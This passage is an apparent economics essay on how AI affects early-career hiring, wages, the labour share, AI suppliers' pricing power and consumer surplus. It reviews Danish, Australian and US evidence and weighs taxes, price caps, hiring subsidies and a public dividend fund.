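Payroll data of this kind can detect a small change in one age group within months, but they don't show whether the firms that stopped hiring used AI. Two Danish studies do have that information. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots. The largest effect consistent with their data is a fall of 0.33 percentage points in the share of early-career workers at those workplaces. About 43 per cent of workplaces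 encouraged chatbots, so the largest effect on all workplaces together is:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8 per cent, so encouraging chatbot use could account for at most about a quarter of the fall.

Comparing firms that have adopted AI with those that haven't has two weaknesses. About 40 per cent of workers at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training had used a chatbot at work anyway, which makes the comparison less clear. And if firms stop hiring juniors because they *expect* AI to do the work soon, adopters and non-adopters may cut back equally. There would then be no difference between them, even though AI caused the cuts.

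A newer study from Denmark's central bank did find a difference in employment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11 per cent further behind their earlier trend than non-adopters, up from 6 per cent after two years. The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired less, especially in AI-exposed occupations, rather than laying people off.

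The slowdown was especially clear among younger and more highly educated workers, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). There was no clear effect on wages or total employment in Denmark. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said this suggested that people who might have joined the adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere.

The two Danish results may both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, almost a year before Bonin and colleagues' records do. They also define adoption by what workers said about their employer's policy, while Bonin and colleagues rely on firms' own reports of using AI. But firms choose when to adopt, and a small firm that has just grown quickly may both buy new software and fall behind its recent trend. Even Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the employment decline in AI-exposed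 industries to adoption.

Australian figures are less alarming. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the country's employment department (DEWR), reports that employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. In its statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with about 2 per cent less employment than earlier trends implied. That result is not statistically significant when the department uses either of two other measures of exposure, or when it leaves the pandemic out of the earlier period. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of older workers.

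In November, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), a staff note from Australia's central bank, described the signs of weakness among young workers in jobs exposed to AI as tentative. The Australian Bureau of Statistics asked employers directly and reported the results in *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026). About 82 per cent said AI had not affected their vacancies, 4 per cent said it had reduced them and less than 1 per cent said it had increased them. In information media and telecommunications, 16 per cent reported a reduction. These are shares of businesses, not jobs, so they could understate the effect of a few large employers.

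*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even after counting people outside the official figures who said they wanted a job. The finding is compatible with the decline in more exposed jobs in the ADP payroll records, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop isn't unemployed. In those records, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

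Hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to AI has clearly slowed relative to other jobs, but nobody has yet established how much of the slowdown AI caused. The people affected may lose little income at first, but they will lose more later if, for example, they take a shop job that teaches them less than a software job would have.

### Pay, profit and the labour share

Most Danish workers who already had jobs did not get higher pay from using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85 per cent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other work tasks, and 97.7 per cent said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

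Some users gained by changing occupation. They were more likely to switch than non-users, most clearly into IT support and to some extent into office work, where newcomers need no licence and can often choose their own tools. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other Danish workers. This is some of the best evidence for Autor's hope that AI gives people access to expertise they lack. But it compares switchers with everyone else, and people often change jobs because the new one pays better. Too few users switched to raise the average pay of chatbot users.

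Even when pay rises, owners may gain more. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, argues that AI could narrow the gaps between workers and still make society less equal. In a hypothetical firm, two employees earn $40,000 and $80,000, and the owner makes $30,000. AI then raises the junior employee's pay to $50,000 and the owner's profit to $70,000, while the senior employee's pay stays the same. The senior employee used to earn twice as much as the junior and now earns 1.6 times as much, but the workers' share of the firm's income has fallen from 80 to 65 per cent.

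Leigh cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Households that own a lot of capital get most of that return and can reinvest it, so the wealth gap between them and other households grows over time.

The same calculation for a whole country gives the labour share, but a fall in a single year is weak evidence of AI's effects. Suppose workers receive $52 of every $100 of national income. If a boom in data-centre construction then adds $4 of profit for chip makers and changes nothing else, the labour share drops from 52 to 50 per cent even though AI has replaced no workers. The share also changes as the economy speeds up and slows down, because profits swing more than wages. And America's labour share was already lower in the 2010s than in 2000, before chatbots could have affected it.

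A more convincing test would follow industries or firms for several years and check whether labour's share of income fell furthest where AI spread most. The Danish central bank's study does this for employment. It found no change in wages, but labour's share still falls if a firm sells as much as before with fewer staff at the same wages.

### What an AI supplier can charge

Many businesses now rent AI from a handful of companies, whereas factories used to buy their machines. Leigh warns that these companies could become toll roads for the whole economy. If every bank, law firm and retailer needs the same few models, the suppliers can take part of what each of them gains.

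*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) discusses the two main reasons economists have to take this seriously. Korinek and Vipra study how economies of scale and scope can push AI markets towards concentration. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, a company that sells a billion answers must charge $1.01 for each to break even, while one that sells ten billion needs only 11 cents. A model that can draft contracts as well as write code also spreads its training cost over more customers. Athey and Scott Morton study how pricing by a supplier with market power affects a country that imports its AI, including adoption, the pay of displaced workers and the country's welfare.

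The next-best model limits how much the leading AI company can charge. Suppose the leading model saves a bank $1 million a year before the supplier's fee, and an open-weight model saves it $900,000 after computing costs. The leading supplier can't charge more than $100,000, or the bank will switch. If the open-weight model saved only $200,000, the supplier could charge up to $800,000.

If open-weight models are only about three months behind, as Naam estimates, a leading supplier can charge at most what that lead is worth to the customer, plus the cost of switching. The lead is worth almost nothing to someone who drafts routine letters, but a company defending itself against hackers might pay a great deal for it.

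Falling AI prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. A monopolist whose costs fall by nine-tenths will usually cut its price too, because a lower price attracts more customers. The margin between price and cost, including the cost of training the next model, is better evidence.

Competition among suppliers is good for customers, but it can hurt workers whose jobs AI can do. Jackson and Kanik's model has three groups of workers. Translators and routine coders compete directly with AI, so their pay falls with its price, even while total output grows. Doctors, teachers and managers, whom AI doesn't replace, see their pay rise in line with the economy. The engineers and researchers who build AI gain fastest, because AI companies and ordinary firms both want to hire them. While AI is gradually replacing the first group, the model implies:

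builders' pay ÷ replaceable workers' pay = *k* × *A*^(1/*s*)

Here *A* is how productively the AI industry turns labour into AI, *s* is the builders' share of the industry's costs, and *k* is a constant. If builders account for half the costs, doubling *A* multiplies the pay ratio by four. The formula doesn't include the number of people in each group, so retraining a translator as an engineer would help that translator but wouldn't narrow the pay gap between the two occupations.

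A monopolist would charge more for AI than competing companies would, so firms would adopt it more slowly. Translators' pay would then fall less, and engineers' pay would rise less. But total output would be lower, and the monopolist would take part of it. Naam counts on competition to pass AI's value to users, but competition would also speed up the pay cuts for people who do the same work as AI.

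### What users get beyond what they pay

Naam cites an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that in mid-2025 AI created about $14 of value for consumers for every dollar of revenue its makers received. The estimate is based on how much users would have to be paid to give AI up. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would want $300 to go without it for a month gets $280 of value beyond the price. Economists call this difference consumer surplus, and national income statistics mostly leave it out.

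If the estimate is roughly right, AI companies keep only a small part of the value they create for consumers. But society doesn't necessarily gain $14. A job applicant might want a lot of money to give up a chatbot that every rival keeps, yet be no worse off if all of them lost it. These surveys count the applicant's full price as value. They also leave out losses to people who aren't counted as users, such as illustrators who no longer get commissions. And because AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to improve their models, investors may be subsidizing users. Users would lose any such subsidy if investors began to demand a profit.

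### Policies that would change the division

When total output grows, a government can in principle make every group better off. Jackson and Kanik calculate how much tax money it would have to transfer from the people who build AI to the workers AI replaces. The numbers in the table are invented but follow the pattern in their model.

| | Before AI | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of replaceable workers | 30 | 20 | 15 |
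| Income of AI builders | 20 | 40 | 85 |
| Income of other workers | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Tax on builders that restores replaceable workers' old income | none | 25% | 18% |
| Tax on builders that gives every group an equal share of growth | none | 40% | 53% |

A tax that keeps replaceable workers at their old standard of living has to rise at first but can later fall, because the builders' income eventually grows much faster than those workers' losses. A tax that shares the growth equally has to keep rising. Under either tax, the builders end up with more than they had before AI.

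The main objection is that people respond to taxes. Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone works the same amount at any tax rate, but a heavily taxed engineer could move abroad or retire early. Governments would also struggle to distinguish workers who build AI from those who compete with it, since a programmer may switch from one group to the other within a year.

Taxing AI companies' profits avoids that problem and has some industry support. Jackson and Kanik note that OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on capital gains at the top, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said taxes may have to fall on AI companies specifically. In their model, however, a monopolist's profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces, so the tax would raise too little when the first workers needed help, although it could eventually cover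 the whole cost. The tax would also be harder to use in a country that imports its AI, because the profits arise elsewhere.

A tax on each use of AI would be harder to avoid and would slow the replacement of workers, but it would also discourage uses that help people, such as the cheap legal advice that lets a tenant hold out for a fair settlement. Acemoglu and colleagues propose the more modest step of taxing workers and software alike, which would only remove an existing reason to prefer software.

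Governments could instead limit what AI suppliers charge by capping prices or making it easier for customers to switch. In Jackson and Kanik's model, lowering a monopolist's price to the competitive level raises total output and leaves more to redistribute. But a regulator would have to know the competitive price, which is hard when costs can fall severalfold within a year. A cap set too low would leave companies unable to pay for training new models, and one set too high would have no effect. Cheaper AI would also make replaceable workers' losses come sooner, so the policy would work best alongside compensation for them.

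If firms are hiring fewer beginners, a subsidy for first jobs would address the problem directly, but much of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. Suppose the government pays $5,000 for each young recruit, and firms that would have hired 90 people hire 100. The government has then spent $500,000 to create ten jobs, or $50,000 per job. That might be worthwhile if the ten would otherwise never have learned the trade, but it would be a waste if the hiring slowdown was temporary.

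The most direct answer to Leigh's worry about capital is to give more people some of it, for example through a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. People would then gain from automation even if it cut their wages. The objection is that a dividend large enough to matter would be expensive. A fund with $1 trillion of shares that paid out 4 per cent a year could give 250 million people $160 each per year.
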